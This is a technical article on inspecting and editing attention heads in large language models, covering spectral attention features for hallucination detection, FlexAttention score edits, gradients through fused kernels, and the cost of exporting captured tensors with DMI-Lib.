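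The vectors all have length one, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure the size of each table. To find σ₁, a program starts with a random v, computes u = Sv and then Sᵀu, rescales the result to length one, and uses it as the next v. Each round multiplies the part of v along v₁ by σ₁² and the part along v₂ by σ₂², so v₁ comes to dominate and the length of Sv approaches σ₁. If σ₁ is 14 times σ₂, one round shrinks the v₂ part 196-fold relative to the v₁ part. If the ratio is only 1.22, a hundredfold reduction takes about 12 rounds. Glassbox's examples use a randomized variant that multiplies several random vectors at once.

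The published formula has no causal mask, so S includes scores between each token and later tokens, which the head never uses. Leaving these scores out would take little extra computation. For token i, the program would multiply the query by a running sum of the keys up to i, each weighted by its entry in v.

### Probe vectors in place of the values

The softmax rules out this shortcut for the pattern A, because A isn't a product of two thin tables. But a fused kernel already multiplies A by something, namely the values. It treats them as plain numbers, and its running maximum and running sum don't depend on them. Glassbox therefore has a kernel that takes probe vectors in place of the values. For a probe p, the output for token i is

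$$(Ap)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,p_j$$

The choice of probe determines what the output measures. With the invented pattern for "Ann saw Ann":

| Probe | Output for the three tokens | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1, 0.119, 0.844 | Attention to the first token |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0, 0.881, 0.042 | Attention to the second token |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1, 0.119, 0.958 | Attention to either "Ann" |
| (0, 1, 2) | 0, 0.881, 0.270 | Average position attended to, counting from zero |
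| (1, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | Row sums, useful as a check |

A probe with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere returns column j of the pattern, so L such probes, one per position, return the whole pattern, but inefficiently. If the kernel handles 128 probes at a time, one per entry of a value vector, a 16,384-token pattern takes 128 launches. Each launch recomputes every score, and the results fill the same 512 MiB per head.

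Singular values of A also require products with its transpose, which add up columns instead of rows. The weights in a column come from different rows, so each needs its own row's L (the log-sum-exp):

$$(A^\top u)_j = \sum_{i \ge j} e^{S_{ij} - L_i}\,u_i$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the scaled score. FlashAttention's backward kernel computes a product of this form during training because the gradient with respect to the values is Aᵀ times the gradient with respect to the head outputs.

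### The features on offer

vLLM's draft post lists five groups of features. The first consists of the leading singular values of S. The second is the diagonal of A, the self-attention weights that *LLM-Check* uses.

The third group measures the attention each token receives. It comes from Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, whose method, LapEigvals, treats the pattern as a graph. It uses the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each token's total received attention on the diagonal, minus A. In a model that can't look ahead, this matrix is zero above the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are simply its diagonal entries:

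$$\lambda_j = \sum_{i \ge j} A_{ij} - A_{jj}$$

This is the attention that token j receives from later tokens. In the invented pattern, the three values are 0.963, 0.042 and 0.

The fourth group compares the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of A. The post calls this group "tracker" and cites *Attention Tracker*, but that method measures a different quantity, the total attention to the user's instruction. Its results on prompt injection therefore don't apply to Glassbox's version.

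The last group, "routing", starts by dividing each column of A by the square root of the attention that column's token receives. The largest singular value of the resulting matrix M is always 1, so the second largest, σ₂, is the informative one. A σ₂ near 1 means that the attention splits into parts with few connections between them.

Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) prove in *Self-Attention as Transport* that singular values can't distinguish a matrix from its transpose, in which every connection runs the other way. This matters little in a language model, where the mask already fixes the direction. A more practical problem is that a head attending only to the current token and a head attending only to the previous one have almost identical singular values.

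### Twelve heads in OPT-125m

The post's example uses OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, which generated 64 tokens after "The future of artificial intelligence is". Glassbox took a snapshot every 16 tokens of the two largest singular values of S, for head 0 in each of the 12 layers. The post reports the ratio σ₁/σ₂ for three of them:

| Layer | After 16 tokens | After 32 | After 48 | After 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
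| 1 | 14.1 | 14.4 | 14.1 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 9.12 | 6.3 | 5.33 |
| 7 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.59 | 1.32 |

The post interprets the steady ratio in layer 1 as a fixed pattern, "almost certainly positional", such as constant attention to the first token. It attributes the decline in layer 3 to the growing variety of the text, and takes the low ratio in layer 7 as a sign of several patterns at once.

These readings are guesses, because the post doesn't compare the ratios with the heads' attention patterns. The ratio is also a poor measure of how sharply a head attends. If all of a head's scores are equal, S has only one nonzero singular value and the ratio is infinite, yet the head spreads its attention evenly. A head that attends sharply to the previous token can have a ratio close to 1, even though its pattern is clearly positional.

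OPT-125m adds the same learned vector to every key. This changes all the scores in a row by the same amount, so the softmax cancels it out. But it also adds a rank-one matrix to S, which can increase σ₁. Part of the ratio of 14 may therefore come from a term that has no effect on attention. Subtracting the average key from every key before computing the singular values would remove it.

### The cost of a snapshot

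Glassbox extends vLLM's Triton attention backend, which runs a fused kernel. It lets the kernel run as usual and then saves the queries. At set intervals, it reads the keys from the KV cache and computes the features, so if the cache is in 8-bit format, it uses the same rounded keys as the kernel. It can't edit anything.

The post defers overhead figures to a later one. In early December 2026, vLLM's list of published posts included neither this draft nor a follow-up. The published command for serving a model includes `--enforce-eager`, which turns off CUDA graphs but keeps the fused attention kernel. Without CUDA graphs, every token takes longer, including those between snapshots.

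The amount of computation the snapshots need depends mostly on whether the features come before or after the softmax. At 16,384 tokens, a product taken before the softmax requires 4 million multiplications per head. Features taken after it require about 17 billion, because the kernel has to go through all the scores again to compute the pattern, even though the probe doesn't store it.

For a single head, one such pass takes at least 0.1 milliseconds on an A100, which is negligible. For all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, it takes at least 0.11 seconds, about the time needed to generate 13 tokens. With a snapshot every 64 tokens, each pass would slow generation by at least 20%, and computing singular values takes at least two passes. This is why Glassbox lets users choose the heads, layers and interval separately for each group of features.

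Each snapshot covers the whole text so far, so long intervals don't skip any tokens, but a brief change in attention is only a few rows among thousands. Short answers may also end before the first snapshot. The sample configuration takes at most one snapshot every 32 tokens, while the median answers in the three hallucination benchmarks that Dahlem and colleagues used are 7, 10 and 31 tokens long.

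Red Hat's team also ran the same Glassbox code on GPT-2 and on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which uses grouped-query attention. They don't report a test on multi-head latent attention. The shortcut for S would work there too, with the absorbed queries and the 576 numbers cached per token as the two thin tables.

### Evidence on hallucination

Maniloff publishes Glassbox's code. The post suggests using the features to detect hallucinations, task drift and other failures, but it doesn't test any of these uses. The closest evidence comes from Dahlem and colleagues, who also work at Red Hat. They computed the features from complete attention patterns instead of using Glassbox. Each model processed a question together with a correct or hallucinated answer from the benchmark, rather than writing its own answer.

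They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the benchmark HaluEval, the length of the answer alone reached 0.96, because the hallucinated answers were much longer. Any feature that steadily rises or falls with length would look like an excellent detector there. Self-attention tends to fall, since a token that spreads its attention evenly over i tokens gives itself a weight of only 1/i. Dahlem and colleagues therefore compared only answers of similar length and removed the remaining correlation with length:

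| Signal | Model | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | MedHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation of σ₂ of M across layers | GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| The same | Pythia-160M | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Three routing features combined | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| LLM-Check, self-attention | GPT-2 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| The same | Pythia-160M | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Check, hidden states | GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
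| The same | Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The paper's summary gives a range of 0.62 to 0.84 for the routing features, but its full results go as low as 0.53. The highest scores all come from HaluEval, where answer length is hardest to rule out as an explanation. Almost none of the shortest answers there are hallucinated and almost all of the longest are, so the comparison depends on medium-length answers.

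Even these numbers are somewhat inflated, because Dahlem and colleagues used the labels to decide whether high or low values of each feature indicate a hallucination, so no result can fall below 0.5. The direction also changes between benchmarks, as hallucinated answers were associated with concentrated attention on HaluEval but with spread-out attention on MedHallu, which covers medical questions. They estimate that a working detector would need 50 to 100 labelled examples to set the direction and threshold.

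Hidden states, which ordinary hooks can read, did as well as attention features or better in most cases. LLM-Check's hidden-state score was best or tied for best in 7 of the 11 combinations of model and benchmark where it could be computed. Other hidden-state methods may depend on length too. *EigenTrack* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.94, but a simplified version of it scored only 0.50 to 0.63 in Dahlem and colleagues' tests. Someone who only wants to detect hallucinations therefore has little reason so far to prefer attention features. Their advantage would be showing how attention went wrong, but the link between "concentrated" or "spread-out" attention and a particular kind of error is still a hypothesis.

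### A proposal to stop requests from inside vLLM

Glassbox can write its features to a file or send them to a server's monitoring system, but it can't act on them. A proposal to vLLM's developers, number 36998, would add an observation plug-in that reads a model's hidden states and activations during a run and decides whether the server continues or aborts the request. The Glassbox team was building a prototype that would use the plug-in to stop a response when attention features suggest a hallucination. With an AUROC around 0.7, such a rule would either cut off many correct answers or miss many wrong ones.

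vLLM doesn't seem to have adopted the proposal. vLLM's documentation from July 2026 lists several types of plug-in, but no observation plug-in. Since version 0.18.0 vLLM has had a built-in way to extract hidden states, which Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, presents mainly as a tool for training the small draft models that speed up generation. It doesn't cover attention patterns.

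## Editing attention without leaving the fused kernel

vLLM Hook's analyzer, FlashInspect and Glassbox show what a head attended to. To find out whether that attention mattered, a researcher has to change it and compare the model's answers. Many switch to eager attention for this, but few of the common edits need it. Most of them change something that enters or leaves the fused kernel, and newer kernels also accept a small function that changes the scores inside.

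### What each edit has to change

| Edit | What the researcher changes | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, scale or patch a head | z | At most a replacement z |
| Make a head attend only to the first token | z | The first token's value |
| Remove one token's contribution and leave the other weights alone | z | One weight and one value |
| Scale a token's contribution to all later tokens | Its value | Nothing |
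| Draw more or less attention to a token | Its key | Nothing |
| Block or weaken one connection | One score | A kernel that accepts a score function |
| Reuse the pattern from another run | Queries and keys | That run's queries and keys |
| Impose an arbitrary pattern | All scores | A score function and an n × n table |

Edits to z happen at the input to the output projection and work under any kernel. The edits can also be learned. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) introduces a method that trains a soft gate for each head and uses the results to sort heads into those that help with a task, those that interfere and those that make no difference.

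Some edits to the attention pattern can be made on z instead. Penzai's *KnockOutAttentionHeads* sits directly after the softmax and redirects chosen heads to the beginning-of-sequence token, so it requires a stored pattern. A head that puts all its weight on the first token outputs that token's value, so setting $z_i = v_1$ has the same effect under a fused kernel. Penzai also allows partial redirection, which is equivalent to replacing $z_i$ with $m z_i + (1-m)\,v_1$, where $m$ is the share of the original pattern that remains.

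Values and keys enter the kernel from main memory, so a researcher can change them beforehand. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) introduces V-Steer, which multiplies the stored values of chosen tokens by a factor. Since z is a weighted sum of values, this has the same effect as multiplying those tokens' weights after the softmax. V-Steer makes the edit once, during prefill, and the KV cache preserves it for the whole response. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) edits keys instead, which changes the scores, so the softmax redistributes the attention. Neither method can change the attention between just one pair of tokens, because every later token uses the edited value or key.

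A researcher can replace a whole pattern with one from another run without storing the pattern itself, by passing that run's queries and keys to the kernel together with the current run's values. The kernel recomputes the old pattern as it goes. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens. This is also a way to freeze patterns, as Kamath and colleagues did in their "Aunt Sally" experiment. On long prompts, queries and keys take up only about 1% as much space as the patterns.

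An attention pattern that no set of queries and keys produced, such as an average over many prompts, has to be stored as a table. A score function can return the logarithm of each entry, and the softmax turns them back into the original weights if each row sums to one. At four bytes per entry, the table for one head at 16,384 tokens takes 1 GiB.

### A small function inside the kernel

FlexAttention is a PyTorch function that builds a fused attention kernel around code written by the user. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Attention*, designed it for people who invent new kinds of attention and would otherwise have to write a GPU program for each. The user supplies up to two functions:

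- `score_mod` receives a score, its position in the batch, the head number and the positions of the query and the key. It returns a new score.
- `mask_mod` receives the same numbers without the score. It returns true if the query may attend to the key.

The result is the same as looping over every score and applying the function to each one. In practice, PyTorch's compiler translates the function into GPU code and inserts it into a ready-made kernel. The kernel applies the function to each tile of scores before updating the running maximum and sum, so the scores never leave the chip.

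The following code stops token 40 from attending to token 7 in head 5:

```python
import torch
from torch.nn.attention.flex_attention import (
    flex_attention, create_block_mask)

def causal(b, h, q_idx, kv_idx):
    return q_idx >= kv_idx

def cut_edge(score, b, h, q_idx, kv_idx):
    edge = (h == 5) & (q_idx == 40) & (kv_idx == 7)
    return torch.where(edge, -float("inf"), score)

mask = create_block_mask(causal, 1, 1, n, n, device="cuda")
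fused = torch.compile(flex_attention)
z = fused(q, k, v, score_mod=cut_edge, block_mask=mask,
          enable_gqa=True)
```

`score_mod` doesn't receive a layer number. To edit a single layer, a researcher can register a custom attention function in Transformers that uses `cut_edge` in that layer and no score function in the others.

A `mask_mod` could also cut the edge, but the edit can fail without an error. To save time, FlexAttention divides the pattern into blocks, usually of 128 × 128 scores, and records in advance which are fully hidden, partly hidden or fully visible. It skips the hidden blocks and doesn't run `mask_mod` in the visible ones. The code above builds this record once and shares it among all heads, which is fine for a causal mask. But if the mask also cut an edge in head 5 alone, a record built for head 0 could mark that block as fully visible. The kernel would then skip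 `mask_mod` there and leave the edge in place. `score_mod` runs in every block that the kernel computes, so it is safer for editing one head.

During decode, the kernel receives a single query, whose index is 0 even if it belongs to token 5,000, so edits that depend on the query's position need a corrected index. Dong and colleagues use a wrapper that adds the number of earlier tokens to the index. An edit to the attention between two prompt tokens matters only during prefill, but an edit that hides token 7 from the whole response has to stay active for every generated token.

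FlashAttention-4 accepts the same two functions. Colfax Research's *A User's Guide to FlexAttention in FlashAttention CuTe DSL* shows how to write them directly for this kernel, and PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* (March 2026) explains how to have PyTorch generate them by choosing `FLASH` as the backend. With that backend, the compiler writes captured numbers such as 5, 40 and 7 into the kernel, so it must recompile for each new edge, which could take up most of the time in a survey of thousands of edges. Reading the positions from a small tensor with one entry per head avoids recompiling and lets each head lose a different edge. Dao-AILab's *flash-attention fa4-v4.0.0.beta17*, released in June 2026, also added support in the kernel's own interface for numbers that can change at run time.

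### Before or after the softmax

Setting a score to minus infinity and setting a weight to zero both remove a connection, but they can change the head's output in opposite directions. Take the row with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 0 and values of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and remove the second key:

| | Normal | Score set to −∞ | Weight set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on key 1 | 0.087 | 0.114 | 0.087 |
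| Weight on key 2 | 0.237 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight on key 3 | 0.644 | 0.844 | 0.644 |
| Weight on key 4 | 0.032 | 0.042 | 0.032 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.763 |
| Head output | 26.21 | 28.14 | 21.47 |

Setting the second key's score to minus infinity redistributes its weight among the other keys. Its value of 20 was below the average, so the output rises. Zeroing the weight only removes its contribution of 0.237 × 20, so the output falls.

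`score_mod` can't produce the last column, because the softmax always rescales what it returns. A hook on z can:

$$z_i' = z_i - A_{ij}\,v_j$$

In the example this gives 26.21 − 0.237 × 20 = 21.47. The researcher needs the value and the weight, which vLLM Hook's method or FlashInspect can supply. Unlike the formula for blocking a connection, this one contains no division, so it doesn't magnify rounding errors when the weight is close to one.

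The two edited outputs differ only by a factor of $1 - A_{ij}$, here 0.763. In a real head, they are vectors that point in the same direction and differ in length. The choice between them hardly matters when the weight is small, but it can decide the result when a head puts most of its attention on the first token, as the nnterp example showed.

Edits to a whole passage don't need a score function if the kernel returns L. *AutoIndexer* (2026), a method for generating text in a flexible order, splits the keys into two groups, runs FlashAttention-4 on each, and merges the outputs into one exact softmax. A researcher could use the same merge to strengthen or weaken attention to a passage. If $z^P$ and $L^P$ come from the passage and $z^R$ and $L^R$ from the remaining keys, adding β to every score in the passage gives

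$$z = \frac{e^{L^P+\beta}\,z^P + e^{L^R}\,z^R}{e^{L^P+\beta} + e^{L^R}}$$

Let the passage be the first two keys of the worked row. Then $z^P$ is 17.31 with $L^P$ = 2.313, and $z^R$ is 30.47 with $L^R$ = 3.049. With β = 0, the formula gives the normal output, 26.21. With β = log 2, which doubles the passage's exponentials, the output is 24.03, and as β goes to minus infinity, it approaches 30.47. Running the kernel once per group is enough to compute this layer's output for every β, but the later layers must run again for each β.

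### How fast these kernels are

FlexAttention's speed relative to hand-written kernels has changed a lot in two years. Its original version uses Triton, a language for GPU programs. A ratio above 1 means that FlexAttention was faster:

| Date and version | Hardware | Compared with | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, Triton, seven kinds of attention | H100, A100, A6000 | FlashAttention-2 | 0.68–1.43 |
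| The same, decoding one token | H100, A100, A6000 | FlashAttention's decoding kernel | 0.93–1.45, with one outlier of 5.37 |
| March 2026, Triton | Nvidia's Hopper generation (H100, H200) | FlashAttention-3 | about 0.6 |
| Undated, FlashAttention-4 backend, forward pass | Hopper | FlashAttention-3 | 0.95 |
| March 2026, FlashAttention-4 backend, ALiBi, forward pass | H200 | FlexAttention in Triton | 1.30–1.54 |
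| The same | B200 | FlexAttention in Triton | 1.2–2.1 |

ALiBi penalizes each score by an amount that depends on the head and the distance between the tokens. It is the closest of these tests to `cut_edge`, which is also a simple operation on every score. Nobody seems to have timed an interpretability edit itself.

Attention accounts for roughly a fifth of the arithmetic when Llama-3.1-8B processes 16,384 tokens. If attention ran at 60% of its normal speed, prefill would take about 15% longer, whereas eager attention at least doubles the prefill time. Dong and colleagues also ran FlexAttention with CUDA graphs. If the edit reads its positions from a tensor, changing that tensor's contents should change the edit without recording a new graph.

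FlexAttention rounds slightly differently from the model's usual kernel, although Dong and colleagues found its errors no larger than those of the kernels they compared it with. The control run for an edit should use the same FlexAttention kernel with the edit disabled, so that the measured effect doesn't include the change of kernel.

The FlashAttention-4 backend requires a Hopper or newer GPU, so A100 users can only use Triton. FlexAttention has worked on Apple computers since PyTorch 2.13 in July 2026, but the standard attention function is still faster there for dense patterns, including a pattern with one missing edge, according to PyTorch (2026). The software also keeps changing, and the FlashAttention-4 package's release page, *Flash Attention 4* by Guessous, still listed a beta version on 23 September 2026.

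Interpretability tools don't appear to use FlexAttention yet. The library candle_mi offers the same edit through `cut_edge`, with chosen layers, heads and positions, but uses its own attention code. `score_mod` changes scores without storing them, so it is an exception to the V-Steer paper's statement that any change to scores or weights requires the full matrix in GPU memory. The usual steering tools do need that matrix. vLLM includes a FlexAttention backend, so it would be a natural place for such edits on a server.

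### Edits that need care under GQA and MLA

Under grouped-query attention, a score edit is easier to confine to one head than a key edit. `score_mod` receives the query head's number, according to PyTorch's *torch.nn.attention.flex_attention* (2024), so `cut_edge` changes head 5 but not the other three heads in its group. This is worth testing because PyTorch's developers had to fix special cases with grouped heads when they added score functions to FlashAttention-4. The outputs of heads 4, 6 and 7 in that layer should be bit-for-bit identical with and without the edit.

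V-Steer's edit affects every query head in the group because it scales a value they share. The subtraction from z does isolate one head, provided the researcher combines that query head's own weight with the group's value.

In multi-head latent attention, each head has its own scores whether the kernel uses rebuilt keys or absorbed queries, so blocking a connection has the same effect in both forms. FlexAttention works with the rebuilt form, which has 192 numbers per key and 128 per value, because it allows key and value vectors of different lengths. Its default scaling factor is 1/√192, so the user should pass the model's own.

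In the absorbed form, the researcher can remove a contribution by subtracting $A_{ij}\,c_j$ from the latent-space output y before the value up-projection. V-Steer has no stored values to scale during decode, and scaling the latent would also change the keys. There are also fewer kernels to choose from. FlashAttention-4's general interface accepts at most 256 numbers per head, but the absorbed form needs 576, and *flash mla interface*, the code for calling DeepSeek's MLA kernel, doesn't appear to offer a score function.

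### Gradients through a fused kernel

Gradients from one backward pass can estimate the effect of patching each head. A fused kernel's backward pass returns the gradients for queries, keys and values, and a hook can read the gradient at z. Multiplying the gradient at z by the difference between a head's z in two runs estimates the effect of patching that head.

Single connections take a little more work. The kernel discards the gradients for the weights and scores, but a researcher can rebuild them. With φ for the quantity of interest and $g_i$ for its gradient at $z_i$:

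$$\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial S_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,\big(g_i \cdot v_j - g_i \cdot z_i\big)$$

If φ is the head output in the worked row, g is 1. The gradient for the second key's weight is 20, and the gradient for its score is 0.237 × (20 − 26.21) = −1.47. The signs match the two edits in the table, because removing the contribution lowers the output and blocking the score raises it.

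These estimates hold for small changes. If a head puts 0.999 of its attention on one token, z is almost equal to that token's value and the score gradient is close to zero. Blocking the token could still change the output completely, so a researcher who ranks connections by score gradients would miss this connection.

L can cause a less visible error. FlashAttention-4 can return L, but its interface doesn't support gradients for it. If a researcher looks for a steering vector that raises one attention weight, and rebuilds that weight as $e^{S_{ij}-L_i}$, PyTorch will treat L as a constant, so the gradient will leave out the competition between keys. The derivative of the weight with respect to its own score will be A instead of A(1 − A). For the second key, that is 0.237 instead of 0.181. For a weight of 0.98, it is 50 times the correct value.

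Glassbox avoids the problem by running the kernel with a probe vector for token j, because the normal backward pass differentiates the resulting weight correctly.

FlexAttention can also add up score gradients over parts of a prompt. A `score_mod` adds to each score an entry from a small table of zeros, indexed by head, the query's part of the prompt, and the key's part. The zeros don't change the forward pass. In the backward pass, each entry's gradient is the sum of the score gradients for its head and pair of parts. With five parts, this gives 25 numbers per head instead of n² for a prompt of n tokens.

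Computing gradients for tensors that a score function reads requires the Triton backend, because the FlashAttention-4 backend doesn't support it. The FlashAttention-4 backend can still pass gradients through an edited kernel to the queries, keys and values. PyTorch derives the backward version of the score function automatically, but users of FlashAttention-4's own interface have to supply one. Until July 2026, repeated backward passes on the FlashAttention-4 backend could give slightly different gradients for the same input. PyTorch 2.13 added a reproducible mode, which is worth turning on before comparing small differences between heads.

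## DMI-Lib: the cost of moving captured data off the GPU

DMI-Lib copies a model's internal tensors off the GPU while the model keeps running, but it can't edit them. Yu and colleagues at the University of Maryland presented the library in May 2026. Every method of reading heads eventually requires this kind of copying, because a researcher who wants to keep a pattern has to move it from the GPU to the host, the computer that contains the GPU. The link between the two is slow, and a poorly managed transfer stalls the model.

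### A narrow link

An H100 reads its main memory at about 3.35 terabytes per second. Its PCIe link to the host carries at most 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, about a fiftieth as much. The following estimates are for Llama-3.1-8B and assume that both the GPU and the link run at top speed:

| | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill with fused attention | 15 ms | 0.3 s |
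| Exporting the residual stream after every layer | 4 ms | 0.07 s |
| Exporting queries, keys, values and z | 10 ms | 0.17 s |
| Exporting all attention patterns | 34 ms | 8.6 s |

The first two exports can finish while the model is still computing, but the export of the patterns can't. The residual stream takes 256 KiB per token however long the prompt is. One token's rows in the patterns take 2 KiB for every token in the prompt, so they take more space than the residual stream once the prompt exceeds 128 tokens. Half of each pattern is zeros for later tokens, which eager attention stores and a hook that copies the tensor also copies.

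Decode puts much less load on the link. At a context of 16,384 tokens, transferring the new rows of all 1,024 heads takes half a millisecond, while the decode step takes at least 5 milliseconds.

Bandwidth is only part of the cost, because an ordinary hook also makes the model wait. Python requests the copy and does nothing else until the data arrive, so the GPU runs out of work. Yu and colleagues separated these costs in a test on Qwen3-1.7B, with one prefill of 64 prompts of 128 tokens followed by ten decode steps:

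| Method | Added to prefill | Added to the last decode step |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's built-in option for hidden states | 106% | 11% |
| PyTorch hooks | 114% | 117% |
| DMI-Lib without its GPU buffer | 22% | 64% |
| DMI-Lib | 1.4% | 5.1% |

Hugging Face's option barely disturbs the computation but stops for each transfer. This slows prefill, where a single pass produces a lot of data. PyTorch hooks also interrupt the computation, so they are slow in both prefill and decoding. Without its buffer, DMI-Lib has to call Python at every hook, and nearly all of its overhead then comes from interrupting the computation rather than from the transfer.

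### From the hook to the host

DMI-Lib splits the work so that the model waits only for a copy within the GPU's own memory:

1. DMI-Lib installs its hooks before the server records its CUDA graphs, which vLLM does at start-up. Each hook is a GPU operation, so it becomes part of the graph.
2. During a run, the operation copies the tensor into a ring buffer on the GPU. This is a fixed region of memory, separate from the KV cache, whose space DMI-Lib reuses once it has exported the contents. The model can then continue.
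3. The operation writes a 64-byte note to a second ring in the host's memory, giving the location and length of the data.
4. A CPU thread keeps checking for notes. When enough have accumulated, it transfers the data in one batch while the GPU works on the next layers.
5. Other threads label the data, split them by request and token, and can write them to a database.

The GPU exports only raw bytes, with no layer name or request number. The host can add these afterwards because the hooks that will run and their order are known in advance. If several GPUs share a model, each has its own ring and marks its records with its own number, and the researcher joins the pieces later.

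Storing the captured data adds a little time. In a test on Qwen3-4B, ten batches took 384 seconds without a database, 389 with one in memory and 403 with one on disk. The main benchmarks kept the database in memory, so writing to disk should add a few percent to their times.

If the hooks produce data faster than the link can carry it, the ring fills up, and a larger ring only delays this. In Llama-3.1-8B, one layer's attention pattern for a 16,384-token prompt takes 16 GiB, which wouldn't fit in the 2 GB ring that Yu and colleagues used in their memory test.

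When the ring is full, DMI-Lib waits by default, which preserves all the data but slows the model down. It can instead stop recording some requests, either the most recent arrivals or all those that don't match a rule set by the user. The host writes a list of the requests to record, which the copying operation reads from memory on every run, so the list can change without a new CUDA graph.

### Overhead with and without attention patterns

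The low figures for DMI-Lib all come from tests without attention patterns:

| Test | Exported data | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Offline batches, Hugging Face code | 34–42 tensors, mostly hidden states | 1.0–3.3% |
| The same | 224–280 tensors, seven per layer | 0.4–6.8% |
| Prefill only | A small set of tensors | 13–32% |
| Prefill only | 325 tensors, including patterns from eager attention | 575–726% |
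| Prefill only, dropping some requests | Part of the data | 56%, down from 692% |

The offline tests used an H100 and ordinary chat conversations, with prompts averaging 211–247 tokens and responses averaging 400–549. Most of the running time was therefore spent decoding, when the link has spare capacity. PyTorch hooks and NNsight were far slower than DMI-Lib in the same tests. On a vLLM server handling up to 16 requests per second, exporting hidden states with DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, the time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

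In the prefill tests with all 325 hooks on, the link was full and PyTorch hooks were hardly worse than DMI-Lib, at 807%, because clever scheduling of transfers can't increase the link's bandwidth. Yu, Xiong and colleagues had already warned in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Deep Model Inspection*, a poster on an earlier version of DMI-Lib, that exporting every intermediate tensor would easily saturate the link.

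Copying and exporting the data must cause most of the jump in overhead. Dropping requests from the recording cut the overhead from 692% to 56% without changing how the model computes attention. Eager attention is slower than fused attention, but it can therefore explain at most 56 of the 692 percentage points.

The same two overheads give a rough estimate of how much data the dropping policy discarded. An overhead of 692% means the run took 7.9 times as long as normal, and 56% means 1.6 times. If the link was busy throughout the slower run, it could carry only about a fifth as much data in the faster run, so around four in five requests went unrecorded.

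A later benchmark, ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, measured prefill of Qwen3-4B on an A100. It comes from the team behind DMI-Lib, so its results need some caution. DMI-Lib's overhead fell from 14% with one prompt to 2.7% with a batch of 32. vLLM's built-in extraction feature, which Schmitt-Ulms described, had an overhead of 20% with one prompt and 42% with 32, although it captured only a thirteenth as much data.

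But these figures can't all describe a steady export. The built-in feature captures 37 vectors of 2,560 numbers per token, or 0.19 MB. Thirteen times that amount, at the reported 23,995 tokens per second, is 59 GB per second, while an A100's link to the host carries at most 32. The excess would fill a 2 GB ring in less than a tenth of a second. The 2.7% is therefore probably closer to the overhead of capturing the data than to the overhead of moving all of it to the host.

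Attention patterns from short prompts are small enough to export easily. Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-0.6B with eager attention on a 17-token sentence about John and Mary and captured every pattern. They found a duplicate-token head at (2,2) and a head at (19,4) that attends to the first token from every position. All 448 patterns take about 250 KiB, but at 16,384 tokens they would take 224 GiB.

DMI-Lib can't capture attention patterns under fused attention, according to a footnote in ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, although the project's code repository, *DMI*, lists them among the states that users can access. As of July 2026, the repository described the software as a research preview. It supported Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 models, none of which use multi-head latent attention.

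### How a hook changes the rounding

Most hooks leave a model's output bit-for-bit identical, but hooks on queries and keys can change it slightly by forcing an extra rounding step. Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-0.6B under vLLM and saw the change in BF16 but not in 32-bit precision, which suggests that rounding caused it rather than a faulty hook.

Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, give a formula for the effect. Let f and g be two operations in a row and R the step that rounds to BF16. Depending on whether the model stores the result of f, it computes

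$$R\big(g(R(f(x)))\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad R\big(g(f(x))\big)$$

In Qwen3, f can be the normalisation of a query and g its rotation. According to PyTorch's *portable vllm model inference kernels in helion*, vLLM's unfused code runs these steps one directly after the other, just before attention. Ke and colleagues found that the compiler fuses them and stores only the rotated result.

Suppose normalisation gives a query entry of 1.003, and the rotation multiplies it by 0.75 (its partner in the rotation is zero). Without a hook, the product is 0.75225, which rounds to 0.7539 in BF16. A hook between the two steps forces the model to store the entry in BF16 first, which rounds it to 1, so the product becomes 0.75, the next BF16 number down.

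Hooks on values and z add no rounding step, because values are neither normalised nor rotated and z already leaves the attention kernel in 16 bits. By the same reasoning, a hook on queries and keys should add no rounding step if it is placed after the rotation, which is also the better place for rebuilding attention patterns.

*What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a fused kernel that skipped a rounding step that PyTorch performs before an addition. Of 75,776 BF16 results, 18.4% differed from PyTorch's by one unit in the last place. All of them matched a reference calculation that rounded only once, so the skipped step explains every difference.

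Capturing patterns with DMI-Lib also requires eager attention, which rounds the whole table of scores in each layer. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared eager and fused attention. Every logit agreed to within 0.0001 in 32-bit precision, but in BF16 the largest logit difference averaged 2.08, and the model's top next token changed on 8.0% of prompts. Exporting rotated queries and keys and rebuilding the patterns on the host avoids this change, because the model still runs the fused kernel.

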